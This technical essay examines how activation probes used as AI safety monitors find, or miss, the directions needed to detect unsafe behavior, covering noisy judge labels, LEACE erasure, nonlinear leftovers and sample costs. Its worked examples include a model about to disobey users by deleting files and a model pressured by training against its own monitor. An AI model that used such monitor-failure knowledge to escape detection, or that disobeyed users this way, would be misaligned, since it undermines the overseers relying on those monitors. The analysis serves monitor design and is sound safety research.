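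*How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites several studies in which activations lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the full space. It also draws on earlier work showing that one can manipulate a classifier's gradients by changing how the classifier behaves off the surface that holds the data. Two probes could therefore give the same output for every activation that occurs but appear to use different directions.

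It is fairly well established that activations cluster and curve. It is only a conjecture that a large, varied dataset contains enough staircases to settle the directions for a safety label. The conjecture seems plausible for features that vary separately in ordinary text, such as topic and language. It seems less plausible for harmfulness and refusal, which tend to vary together because developers train models to refuse harmful requests.

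### Coarse, proxy and noisy labels

The choice of label also affects which directions the data can show are needed. Predicting a coarser label may require fewer directions, as with the types of arrhythmia, but never new ones, because a projection sufficient for Y is also sufficient for any function of Y. Ghojogh and colleagues give this result for labels made by applying a cutoff to Y or grouping its values.

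A developer can use several coarse labels to recover directions that a single one misses. Nagler and colleagues restate a theorem by Yin and Li that the subspaces for a rich enough family of yes-or-no labels together span the central subspace of the detailed label. A finite number of these labels is almost always enough. It may therefore be worth fitting directions to several categories of harm, or several cutoffs on a severity score, even if the monitor will output only one verdict.

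A proxy label, such as "the model refused" or "a judge flagged the conversation", is different because it needn't be a function of the true label. It has its own central subspace, which may omit directions needed to predict the true label, include extra ones, or both. In the earlier two-route example, if a judge notices malicious requests (x₁) but never cheating (x₂), x₁ alone is sufficient for predicting the judge's labels. Neither training on more of these labels nor testing against them would show that x₂ is needed.

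Random errors are much less harmful. Suppose annotators mark a fraction a of safe cases as unsafe and a fraction b of unsafe cases as safe, and that these error rates are the same for every activation. Then

P(marked unsafe | x) = a(1 − p(x)) + (1 − b)p(x) = a + (1 − a − b)p(x)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the probability that a case is labeled unsafe is 0.05 + 0.75p(x). This rises with p(x), so the central subspace is unchanged and an ideal predictor trained on the noisy labels ranks cases in the correct order. The same is true whenever a + b is below 1. However, the predicted probabilities are wrong (in this example, a certainly unsafe case gets 0.80), and the developer needs more examples because the signal is weaker. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information about the behavior, and if it exceeds 1, the ranking reverses.

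This reassurance no longer holds if the error rate depends on the activation. Suppose a judge never flags harmless requests but misses 5% of harmful requests in English and 40% of those in other languages. An English request with a 60% chance of being harmful then has a 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% chance of a flag. A request in another language with a 90% chance of being harmful has only a 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% chance, so a monitor that predicts the chance of a flag perfectly ranks the English request as riskier. The judge's labels also add a language direction to the central subspace, even if language is unrelated to harm. A developer could discover the difference in error rates by hand-checking a sample of the judge's verdicts in each language, but not by measuring a single overall error rate.

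## Which of the needed directions can a linear probe find?

A developer with good labels still needs a method that finds the directions. Li proposed one, sliced inverse regression, in 1991. Ordinary regression predicts the label from the activation, which is hard when the activation has thousands of entries. Inverse regression instead estimates how the average activation changes with the label, which only requires taking averages.

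### Two classes give one direction

Ghojogh and colleagues describe the method in steps that amount to the following:

1. Standardize the activations. Subtract the overall mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, so that the entries become uncorrelated with variance 1.
2. Sort the cases into slices by label. For a yes-or-no label, the slices are the two classes.
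3. Average the standardized activations within each slice.
4. Find the principal components of these averages, weighting each average by the size of its slice.
5. Multiply the leading components by Σ^(−1/2) to turn them into directions for the original activations.

With two classes, step 4 is trivial. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of unsafe and safe cases, and m₁ and m₀ their standardized averages. The overall average is now zero, so π₁m₁ + π₀m₀ = 0. The two averages therefore lie on one line through zero, and the method returns a single direction:

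w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means of the original activations. If the means are equal, the method returns no direction. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* cites this limitation as a reason to design separate methods for labels with few categories.

The direction is an old one. Linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, looks for the direction that best separates the class means relative to the spread within the classes. Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, use the fact that its directions are proportional to those of sliced inverse regression. For two classes this is easy to check. Fisher's method uses the average covariance within the classes, Δ, instead of Σ, and the two matrices differ only along the difference in means:

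Σ = Δ + π₁π₀(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

Inverting this shows that Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is a positive multiple of Δ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). A least-squares fit to the labels has the same direction. Logistic regression may weight the entries somewhat differently, but it also gives only one direction.

In the earlier example with two routes to unsafe behavior, the routes are symmetric, so sliced inverse regression finds only x₁ + x₂, which is not sufficient. More detailed labels would help, though more examples would not. *Multi-Group Quadratic Discriminant Analysis via Projection* (2026) notes that Fisher's method finds up to G − 1 directions for G classes. If annotators split the unsafe cases into malicious requests and cheating, the averages of the three resulting classes don't lie on one line, so the method recovers the whole plane of x₁ and x₂.

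### Is that direction one of the needed ones?

Sliced inverse regression needs a condition on the activations themselves. Let the columns of B span the central subspace. The linearity condition, in the form that *A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression* (2022) gives, is that

E(X | BᵀX) is linear in BᵀX

If we know the k numbers that matter, our best guess for every other part of the activation must be a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

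To see why this is enough, we can center the activations so that their overall mean is zero. Once BᵀX is known, the label gives no further information about X, so each class mean is the average of E(X | BᵀX) over that class. Under the linearity condition, E(X | BᵀX) = ΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹BᵀX, which lies in the span of the columns of ΣB. The class means therefore lie there too, and multiplying them by Σ⁻¹ gives vectors in the span of B. So w is a needed direction if it isn't zero, though there may be others.

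If the condition fails, w can include a direction that isn't needed. Suppose x₁ measures how hostile a message is and follows a standard normal distribution, and the message is harmful exactly when x₁ exceeds 1. A second number, x₂ = x₁² − 1 + noise with variance 1, measures emotional intensity, which is high in both very hostile and very friendly messages. Only x₁ is needed. But harmful messages average 1.53 on both numbers, and x₂ has a variance of 3, so w is proportional to (3, 1). With unlimited data, the method would still give x₂ a third of the weight of x₁. (Logistic regression without a penalty would find the right direction here, because x₁ separates the classes perfectly.)

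*A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) notes that the linearity condition holds for any elliptically symmetric distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids, such as the normal. Ghojogh and colleagues add that the condition often holds approximately in high dimensions, because projections of high-dimensional data onto a few directions tend to look normal. This gives some reason to expect it to hold approximately for activations with thousands of entries, but the argument applies to typical directions, and a developer looks for unusually informative ones. Activations also form clusters, so their projections onto some of the directions that matter may well be far from normal.

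### Why the best detector is not the difference in means

Because w includes the factor Σ⁻¹, the direction that best detects a behavior usually differs from the direction in which the behavior moves the activation. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the difference in means estimates it. The filter is the direction from which one can best read the concept, and it is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern.

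In the earlier example of two correlated entries, where unsafe behavior shifts only the first, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means are 1 apart along the pattern, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. They are only 0.78 apart along the filter, scaled to length 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.47, so the filter separates the classes better.

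The filter direction is the better detector, but deleting it removes less information about the concept than deleting the pattern direction does. If a developer deletes the filter direction from the activation, a new linear probe on what remains still has an AUROC of 0.63. Deleting the pattern direction leaves only the second entry, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A good probe's weights are also a poor guide to what a behavior changes. Here the second entry has a weight of −0.8, although the behavior never affects it.

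Fel and colleagues also place these directions on one scale. For a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation of the score v·x with the label, and let V be the variance of the score. When the two classes are equally large, the squared distance between the class means along v equals 4R²V. Maximizing R² alone gives the filter, maximizing R²V gives the difference in means, and maximizing V alone gives the first principal component. The difference in means is thus partway between a probe and principal component analysis. It detects the label somewhat less accurately than the filter, but the activation varies more along it.

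### When the class means are equal

All these methods depend on the class means, so the natural worst case is a behavior that changes the activations without changing their mean. *LEACE* (2023) proves that every linear probe trained in the usual way fails in this case. The paper is about concept erasure, which edits a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a concept such as gender.

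The theorem applies to linear predictors η(x) = b + w·x and to any loss L(η, y) that is convex in the prediction η. Convex means that the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines all qualify. Suppose both classes have the same mean μ. Within class y, convexity gives

average of L(b + w·X, y) ≥ L(b + w·μ, y)

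because b + w·μ is the average prediction in that class. This average prediction is the same number in both classes. Adding up the classes in proportion to their sizes, the loss of the probe is at least the loss of a predictor that ignores the activation and always outputs b + w·μ. So no linear predictor beats the best constant.

The converse also holds for log loss. Start from the best constant prediction, which is the overall share π₁ of unsafe cases. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at that point is

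E[(π₁ − Y)X] = −π₁π₀(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the class means differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights w is nonzero at the best constant prediction, so a small step in w lowers the loss. A linear probe with unlimited data can therefore beat a constant prediction exactly when the class means differ.

The LEACE method uses this result to make a concept unreadable by linear means. For a yes-or-no concept it replaces each activation x by

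x − [w·(x − μ) / w·(μ₁ − μ₀)] (μ₁ − μ₀), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

and μ the overall mean. In the terms above, it measures how much of the concept is present with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift) that make the class means equal, this one changes the activations least on average.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem is about losses and does not fix AUROC at 0.5. An extreme case shows how far from 0.5 the AUROC can be when the class means are equal. Suppose some direction gives every safe case a score of 0, and gives unsafe cases a score of 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both classes average 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of unsafe cases with no false alarms, and the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would never find this direction, because the rare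 scores of −9 would raise its loss at least as much as the common scores of 1 would lower it. Equal means therefore limit linear probes as developers usually fit them, but only sometimes limit what a linear score could do. When the means are equal, a probe fitted optimally with log loss gives every case in its training data the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

Two classes can also have the same mean overall but different means within subgroups. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are in Spanish and 80% of harmless ones are in English. Along one direction, harmful requests average −0.4 in Spanish and 1.6 in English, while harmless ones average −1.6 and 0.4. Harmful requests score 1.2 higher within each language, but both classes average 0 overall. A linear probe could correct for this if language had its own direction, but LEACE would also remove the difference between the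 class means on that direction. He et al. found such a case in chest X-rays. After they used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from image models' outputs, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Two normal classes with different covariances

We can now work out what a linear probe leaves behind in a case where the whole central subspace has a formula. Suppose unsafe activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and safe ones a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives the log-odds, which *RaSE* (2020) uses as a classification rule:

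log-odds = constant + c·x − ½ xᵀAx

c = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀

A = Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹

A monitor can safely discard a direction v only if moving along it never changes the log-odds. Replacing x with x + tv changes them by

t(c·v) − t(xᵀAv) − ½t²(vᵀAv)

This is zero at every x and t only if Av = 0 and c·v = 0, so v must be orthogonal to c and to every column of A. The central subspace is therefore the span of c and the columns of A, and it exists because normal densities are positive everywhere. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Boonstra, Kim and Young, 2025) states this result for any number of classes.

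They also show that the central subspace is the span of the discriminant direction, Δ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and the columns of A. A linear probe can find the discriminant direction, which is always needed, even when the covariances differ. The columns of A supply the other needed directions. These enter the log-odds through squares and products, which a linear probe cannot represent. When the covariances are equal, A is zero and the linear probe can find everything needed. The second direction that Cook and Li found in their data on sick cows is the kind that A adds.

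The number of extra directions can range up to the full width of the activation. Suppose an activation has 5,120 independent entries with mean 0, and each has a variance of 1 in safe cases and 1.1 in unsafe ones. Then A is a multiple of the identity matrix, and all 5,120 directions are needed. The class means are equal and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but the sum of the squared entries, which is nonlinear, has an AUROC above 0.999. A monitor that keeps any 64 directions can reach only about 0.65, however it combines them. If the monitor first rescales all activations to the same length, no difference between the classes remains. Real behaviors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the example shows that differences too small to notice in any one direction can together separate the classes almost perfectly.

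### A label that depends on a product

The cleanest failure of linear probes needs only two numbers. Suppose x₁ is positive when the user asked the model to keep some files and negative when the user asked it to delete them, and x₂ is positive when the model is about to delete them and negative when it is about to keep them. The model is about to disobey when the two have the same sign, so

Y = sign(x₁·x₂)

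where +1 means disobedience. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables.

Reversing the signs of both numbers leaves the label unchanged but flips the sign of every linear score. The scores of each class are therefore symmetric around zero. If we draw one case from each class, the disobedient case is as likely to have the higher score as the lower one, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Both class means are zero, so by the LEACE theorem a standard linear probe can't do better than a constant prediction.

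The classes differ in the covariance between x₁ and x₂, though each number has variance 1 in both classes. When the signs agree, the covariance is the square of the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, which works out to 2/π ≈ 0.64. When the signs disagree, it is −0.64. A quadratic probe, which can use squares and products of the entries, separates the classes perfectly because the product x₁x₂ is positive when the signs agree and negative when they disagree.

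| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁² | 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | 0.83 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 |

Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, even to a nonlinear probe, but together they determine it. The square of x₁ + x₂ gives partial information, because it tends to be larger when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Plugging the two covariances into the formula for normal classes gives a matrix A whose columns are multiples of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the formula identifies the correct plane even though neither class is normal here. Methods that compare covariances, such as sliced average variance estimation, use this fact.

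Better labels would again let the linear methods work. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers data with the same structure, where each quadrant contains one cluster and opposite quadrants share a label. A linear classifier with two outputs can't predict the label, but one with four outputs can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. In the example with files, this would mean separately labeling what the user asked for and what the model is about to do, then comparing the two.

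### An erased background that survives in the covariance

Fel and colleagues found this kind of hidden information in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They trained it on 2,066 images to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird appeared in front of land and every water bird in front of water, so the background predicted the answer as well as the bird did. To stop the model from using the background, they applied LEACE to the activations of one layer (block 9) while continuing to train the whole network.

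At block 9, the original linear probe for the background then had an AUROC of 0.44, and a new linear probe trained on the edited activations had 0.59. Nonlinear probes on the same activations stayed above 0.98. The class means were equal, as LEACE guarantees, but the activations for land and for water still varied along different directions. A developer who tested only linear probes would have concluded that the background was nearly gone. (The linear results aren't exactly 0.5, which is no contradiction, since LEACE equalizes the means only on the data used to fit it and equal means don't fix the AUROC anyway.)

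The later layers could still use the background. Within two layers after block 9, both linear probes worked again. A layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can turn a product back into a direction. For two numbers a and b, the combination

½[ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

has the size of the smaller of the two and the sign of their product. For a = 2 and b = 1 it gives 1, and for a = 2 and b = −1 it gives −1. In the example with files, a linear probe that reads these four units would separate the classes perfectly. A failure of linear probes at one layer may therefore only mean that the model has yet to compute the answer in a form they can read.

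A linear probe's failure could also mean that the information is gone. When Fel and colleagues applied the same erasure at the last layer instead, neither the linear nor the nonlinear probe could detect the background. The linear probe fails in both cases, so only the nonlinear probe can show whether the information is gone or is still there in a form the linear probe can't read.

It is unclear how far this result applies to safety monitors. The researchers removed the difference in means on purpose, and the training task kept rewarding use of the background, so the setting was much harsher than an ordinary model with an ordinary probe. Training a model against its own monitor can create similar pressure. But in a small artificial network, a nonlinear probe could read the concept almost perfectly right after the first erasure, before any further training, so ReLU layers seem to produce some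 nonlinear evidence on their own. This evidence adds little, however, if the class means already differ clearly. When the same team looked for harmful answers in a language model's activations, a probe with a hidden layer improved on a newly fitted linear probe by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, and the gain was similar in a comparison model trained without any penalty for harmfulness.

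## What does it take to find several directions at once?

The difference between two class means is a single direction, so a method that finds several directions from a yes-or-no label has to use more than the means. For example, it can compare how widely the classes spread or measure how the risk changes between nearby activations.

### Comparing the spread of the two classes

Sliced average variance estimation, which Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed in 1991, compares covariances. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, give steps that amount to the following for a yes-or-no label:

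1. Standardize the activations, as in sliced inverse regression.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the standardized activations within each class, S₁ for unsafe cases and S₀ for safe ones.
3. Form the matrix π₁(I − S₁)² + π₀(I − S₀)², where I is the identity matrix and π₁ and π₀ are the class shares.
4. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply them by Σ^(−1/2) to get directions for the original activations.

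The squaring keeps a class with unusually high variance along a direction from canceling one with unusually low variance. In the earlier example, the model disobeys when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, so the covariance between them is 0.64 in one class and −0.64 in the other. The matrix in step 3 is then 0.41 times the identity in the plane of x₁ and x₂ and zero elsewhere, so the method finds the whole plane. It also finds both routes in the two-route example, because safe cases have a variance of only 0.77 along each.

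Li and Zhu (2007) note in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation* that the method finds every direction that sliced inverse regression does. If the class means differ along a direction, that difference accounts for part of the overall variance of 1, so at least one class must have a variance below 1 along it, which the method detects. Li and Zhu also prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples when the label takes finitely many values. With a graded label and a fixed number of cases per slice, the estimate does not converge to the correct answer as n grows.

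The method needs both the linearity condition and constant covariance, which means that the covariance of X given BᵀX is the same for every value of BᵀX. When both hold, every direction the method finds with unlimited data is needed. Glaws and colleagues state that elliptical symmetry guarantees both conditions, but in general it guarantees only linearity. Suppose half of all activations follow a standard normal distribution, the other half follow one with twice the standard deviation, and behavior is unsafe exactly when x₁ exceeds 2. Only x₁ is needed, but 87% of unsafe cases come from the wider half, so the standardized variance of unsafe cases along every other direction is 1.45 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the method would report every direction in the activation as relevant.

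Sliced average variance estimation can also miss needed directions. Suppose a third number, x₃, is negative when a system message has reversed the meaning of the user's instructions, and the model disobeys when x₁x₂x₃ is positive. If the three numbers are independent and standard normal, the two classes have the same means and covariances, so the method finds none of the three directions, even though the three numbers together determine the label.

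### Reweighting a linear classifier

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. The principal support vector machines method fits several of these classifiers and combines their weight vectors. Jin, Ying and Yu (2019) explain in *Distributed estimation of principal support vector machines for sufficient dimension reduction* that the original version cuts a graded response at several values and fits one machine at each cut. The estimated directions are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of ψψᵀ over all the weight vectors ψ. A yes-or-no label allows only one cut, so the method produces one weight vector and one direction.

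The weighted version creates more boundaries by changing the cost of errors. With Y = +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, it chooses ψ and a threshold t to minimize

ψᵀΣψ + λ · average of c(Y) · max(0, 1 − Y[ψ·(x − μ) − t])

where λ is a tuning constant, c(Y) is 1 − π for unsafe cases and π for safe ones, and π is a number between 0 and 1. Under these costs, flagging a case is worthwhile when (1 − π)p(x) exceeds π(1 − p(x)), which simplifies to p(x) > π. Each π therefore gives a flat approximation to a different contour of the risk. If the contours tilt or curve, the weight vectors can point in different directions. Under the linearity condition they all lie in the central subspace, and the estimation error again shrinks like 1/√n.

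Reweighting does not help when the class means are equal, as when x₁x₂ determines the label, because every ψ is then zero by the LEACE theorem. In the two-route example, symmetry again limits the method to x₁ + x₂. The method would generally find both directions if one route were more common than the other.

The computing time of a standard support vector machine grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples. On more than 600,000 records of Boeing 737 landings, the original method would have taken over 25 hours. Jin and colleagues split the data into batches and got similar directions in seconds.

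### Averaging gradients

The gradient ∇p(x) lists how fast the risk changes as each entry of the activation changes. If p depends on x only through BᵀX, every gradient lies in the span of B. The gradient outer product collects them in one matrix:

M = E[∇p(X) ∇p(X)ᵀ]

For any direction v, vᵀMv is the average of (v·∇p(X))², which is zero only if moving along v never changes the risk, at least where activations occur. So when p is smooth and the central subspace exists, the eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span that subspace, even without linearity or constant covariance. Because M averages the outer product of the gradient with itself, it can detect directions along which the gradient averages to zero. For example, if the log-odds equal x₁x₂, the gradient is p(1 − p) times (x₂, x₁), which averages to zero, but M has equal positive eigenvalues for both directions.

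M also weights each direction by how often it matters. If x₂ affects the risk in only one activation in 10,000, its eigenvalue is about 10,000 times smaller than that of an equally strong direction that always matters. Estimation error could easily hide such a small eigenvalue, which is a serious drawback when the behavior of interest is rare.

The gradients are unknown and hard to estimate. In *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain that the usual estimators converge more slowly as the number of needed directions grows. Their method averages gradients over neighborhoods and restores the 1/√n rate, where n is the number of samples, but the developer must know the input distribution. For normal inputs in d dimensions and a polynomial of degree r, their error bound is proportional to dʳ/√n. With d = 5,120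 and r = 2, n would have to be around 5,120⁴, or 7 × 10¹⁴, for the bound to be useful, though the actual error could be much smaller.

### Finding directions before predicting well

A newer result shows that a fitted model can reveal the right directions while its predictions are still poor. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new case from its similarity to each training example. They fit it to data, compute the gradient of the fitted predictor at each training point, and average the outer products. Their theorem assumes that:

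- The response is h(BᵀX) plus normal noise, where h is a polynomial and B has k columns.
- Each entry of X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others.
- The part of h with degree at most q already varies along all k directions.
- The k directions are not too concentrated on any single entry of X.

The number of examples is n = d^(q+δ), with δ between 0 and 1. As d grows, the k leading eigenvectors converge to the central subspace if the kernel meets some regularity conditions.

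One of the paper's test functions adds a fourth-degree term to a linear term in a single direction. The linear term is enough to identify the direction, so q = 1, and finding the direction takes somewhat more than d examples. Accurate prediction with the same regression takes about d⁴ examples. In simulations with d = 100, the estimated direction came close to the true one while the prediction error was still fairly large. A developer could then project the data onto the estimated directions and fit a new predictor with far fewer inputs.

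A product such as x₁x₂ has no linear term, so q = 2, and at d = 5,120 the theorem would require more than 26 million examples. The theorem also doesn't cover monitoring directly, because activations are not independent ±1 entries and a yes-or-no label is not a polynomial plus normal noise. It still gives a reason to try the method with fewer examples than good prediction would need.

### Recursive feature machines on language models

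A recursive feature machine applies the gradient outer product repeatedly. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, run it on the activations of Llama and Gemma models as follows:

1. Fit a kernel regression to the labeled activations at one layer. The similarity of two activations x and z is exp(−√[(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)]/L), where L is a constant and M starts as the identity matrix.
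2. Compute the gradient outer product of the fitted predictor and use it as the new M.
3. Repeat both steps a few times, then take the leading eigenvectors of M.

After step 2, two activations count as less similar if they differ along a direction that influenced the prediction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a slightly different version of the method, one update stretches the needed directions relative to all others.

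Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labeled prompts per concept. With 64 prompts, every gradient is a combination of differences between the 64 training activations, possibly transformed by M. The method can therefore return at most 63 directions, all within the space those differences span.

They compared the method with linear probes on harmful requests to agents (AgentHarm), toxic user messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table lists F1 scores for the best single layer. F1 combines the share of positive cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

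| Dataset | Model | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama 8B | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| AgentHarm | Llama 70B | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma 9B | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.736 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 8B | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 70B | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma 9B | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.676 |
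| TruthGen | Llama 8B | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| TruthGen | Llama 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| TruthGen | Gemma 9B | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The clearest gain was on AgentHarm with the 70B model. On ToxicChat, linear regression was better for all three models, and on TruthGen the differences were mostly tiny. The researchers also combined the directions from all layers in a second predictor. The best combination that included a recursive feature machine beat the best purely linear one in six of the nine cases, by at most 0.042. This comparison slightly favors the recursive feature machine, because three combinations included it and only two were purely linear.

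These results don't isolate the value of extra directions, because a kernel predictor can also fit a nonlinear score along a single direction, which a linear probe can't do. Where the method does no better than a linear probe, one direction may be enough, or there may be too few examples to find a second.

### A narrow first layer

A neural network can learn the directions and the prediction together. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) train all the layers of a network f(Bᵀx) to minimize squared error. The first layer computes k weighted sums, Bᵀx, and f is an ordinary ReLU network. The Beam probe has a similar structure.

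They prove that with unlimited data and a large enough f, the columns of the best B span the central mean subspace. This requires a smooth risk function and the correct k, but no linearity condition. Their model assumes noise of constant variance, which a yes-or-no label doesn't have. The main argument still works, because the squared error splits into

E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] + E[(p(X) − f(BᵀX))²]

The first term is the same for every network. The second can approach zero only if BᵀX is sufficient.

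The theorem assumes that training finds the best network, which nobody can guarantee in practice. In simulations with at most 30 inputs, the network usually did as well as the classical methods or better. With three needed directions and 1,000 examples, its average error (0 is perfect) was 0.075, against 1.68 for sliced average variance estimation. But in a noisy problem with 200 examples, sliced average variance estimation did better, with an error of 0.37 against the network's 1.20.

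The next table shows what each method would find given unlimited data, normally distributed activations, and risk that rises steeply but smoothly where the examples have sharp cutoffs.

| Method | Two routes | Product x₁x₂ | Product x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced inverse regression | x₁ + x₂ only | nothing | nothing |
| Weighted support vector machines | x₁ + x₂ only | nothing | nothing |
| Sliced average variance estimation | both | both | nothing |
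| Gradient outer product, with exact gradients | both | both | all three |
| Narrow network, if training succeeds | both | both | all three |

### When unsafe examples are few

In practice, d is in the thousands and a developer may have only a few hundred unsafe examples. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2015) proves that the error of sliced inverse regression vanishes as the data grow if and only if d/n goes to zero. If d/n stays at a positive value, the estimated direction stays at an angle to the true one.

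For a monitor, the number of unsafe examples matters more than the total number of examples. Suppose an activation has 5,120 independent entries with variance 1 in both classes, the class means are 2 apart, and there are so many safe examples that their mean is known exactly. Each entry of the estimated unsafe mean has an error variance of 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of unsafe examples. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true differences in means is then about 4/(4 + 5,120/n₁).

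| Unsafe examples | Angle to the best direction | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74° | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 49° | 0.83 |
| 5,120 | 27° | 0.90 |
| 51,200 | 9° | 0.92 |

The best possible AUROC here is 0.92. Real probes often do well with far fewer examples than this table suggests, perhaps because activations vary mostly along fewer directions and the penalty on the weights exploits this.

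Sliced average variance estimation is harder because it requires estimating the covariance matrix of the unsafe class, which has 13 million distinct entries. With 100 unsafe examples, all the estimated variance lies in the 99 dimensions those examples span, at about 52 per dimension instead of 1, so the leading directions would be the ones that span the training examples. Even with 51,200 unsafe examples, chance alone would make the estimated variance range from about 0.47 to 1.73 across directions. The two needed directions in the x₁x₂ example, whose true variances are 0.36 and 1.64, would only just stand out.

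Sparsity can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Lin and colleagues assume that only a few entries of the activation matter and that most pairs of entries are uncorrelated. Their method ranks the entries by how much each one's average differs between slices, runs sliced inverse regression on the top ones, and then corrects for correlations. It can be consistent even when d is far larger than n.

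Suppose the difference of 2 between the class means comes from four entries that each shift by 1. With 100 unsafe examples, each shift is 10 standard errors, while the largest chance shift among the other 5,116 entries is about 4 standard errors. A developer could pick out the four entries and reach an AUROC of about 0.92, instead of 0.65. But this works only if the relevant information is concentrated in a few entries, and Shone and Dunlap's weaker results with single neurons give some reason to doubt that it is.

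### Directions that are costly to find

Some directions remain hard to find even when the data contain enough information. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) distinguishes what any algorithm could learn, even one with exponential running time, from what restricted classes of algorithms can learn. For the x₁x₂x₃ label, a search over all sets of three directions would need a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but its running time would grow exponentially with d.

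*The Generative Leap* (2025) calculates how many examples efficient algorithms need when the activations are normally distributed. The number is proportional to

d^max(1, m/2)

where m is an exponent that depends on the label. For the labels here, m is the lowest degree of polynomial whose average differs between the classes. It is 1 if the means differ, 2 if only the covariances differ, as with x₁x₂, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. So the first two cases need a number of examples proportional to d, and the third needs a number proportional to d^1.5. At d = 5,120, that makes the third case about 70 times as expensive, apart from constant factors. The lower bound applies to two broad classes of algorithms, statistical-query methods and low-degree polynomials, and does not rule out a cleverer method.

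Directions can also be easier to find in sequence. If x₁ has a small effect of its own on the risk, an algorithm can find it from the class means. Once x₁ is known, the remaining pattern involves only the product x₂x₃, so m falls to 2. The largest single step determines how hard the whole search is. Labeling one of the three facts separately would have the same effect, which is another reason to label the parts of a complicated behavior. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* notes that rigorous results for several directions are still scarce, because the difficulty depends on how the directions combine.

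### Choosing the number of directions

None of these methods determines how many directions to keep. With finite data, the eigenvalues of unneeded directions are usually not exactly zero. Classical tests start at k = 0 and check whether sampling error could explain all the eigenvalues after the first k. If it could, the test keeps k directions. Otherwise, it repeats the check with k + 1. Such a test can never find more than one direction when it is applied to sliced inverse regression with a yes-or-no label.

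Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, instead choose the number of directions by testing predictions. A reduction method first supplies an ordered list of candidate directions, up to some maximum. For each k, they fit one predictor to the first k candidates and another to the whole list, then compare their losses on held-out data. They stop at the first k for which the smaller predictor is not significantly worse. With log loss and a yes-or-no label, this procedure estimates the structural dimension. Under their conditions, a test at the 5% level overestimates it at most 5% of the time in large samples.

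A developer who adds directions until the loss stops falling can stop too early. When x₁x₂ determines the label, adding x₁ alone doesn't reduce the loss, so the developer would stop at zero directions. A test that compares k directions with the whole list would reject k = 0 and k = 1 and stop at k = 2.

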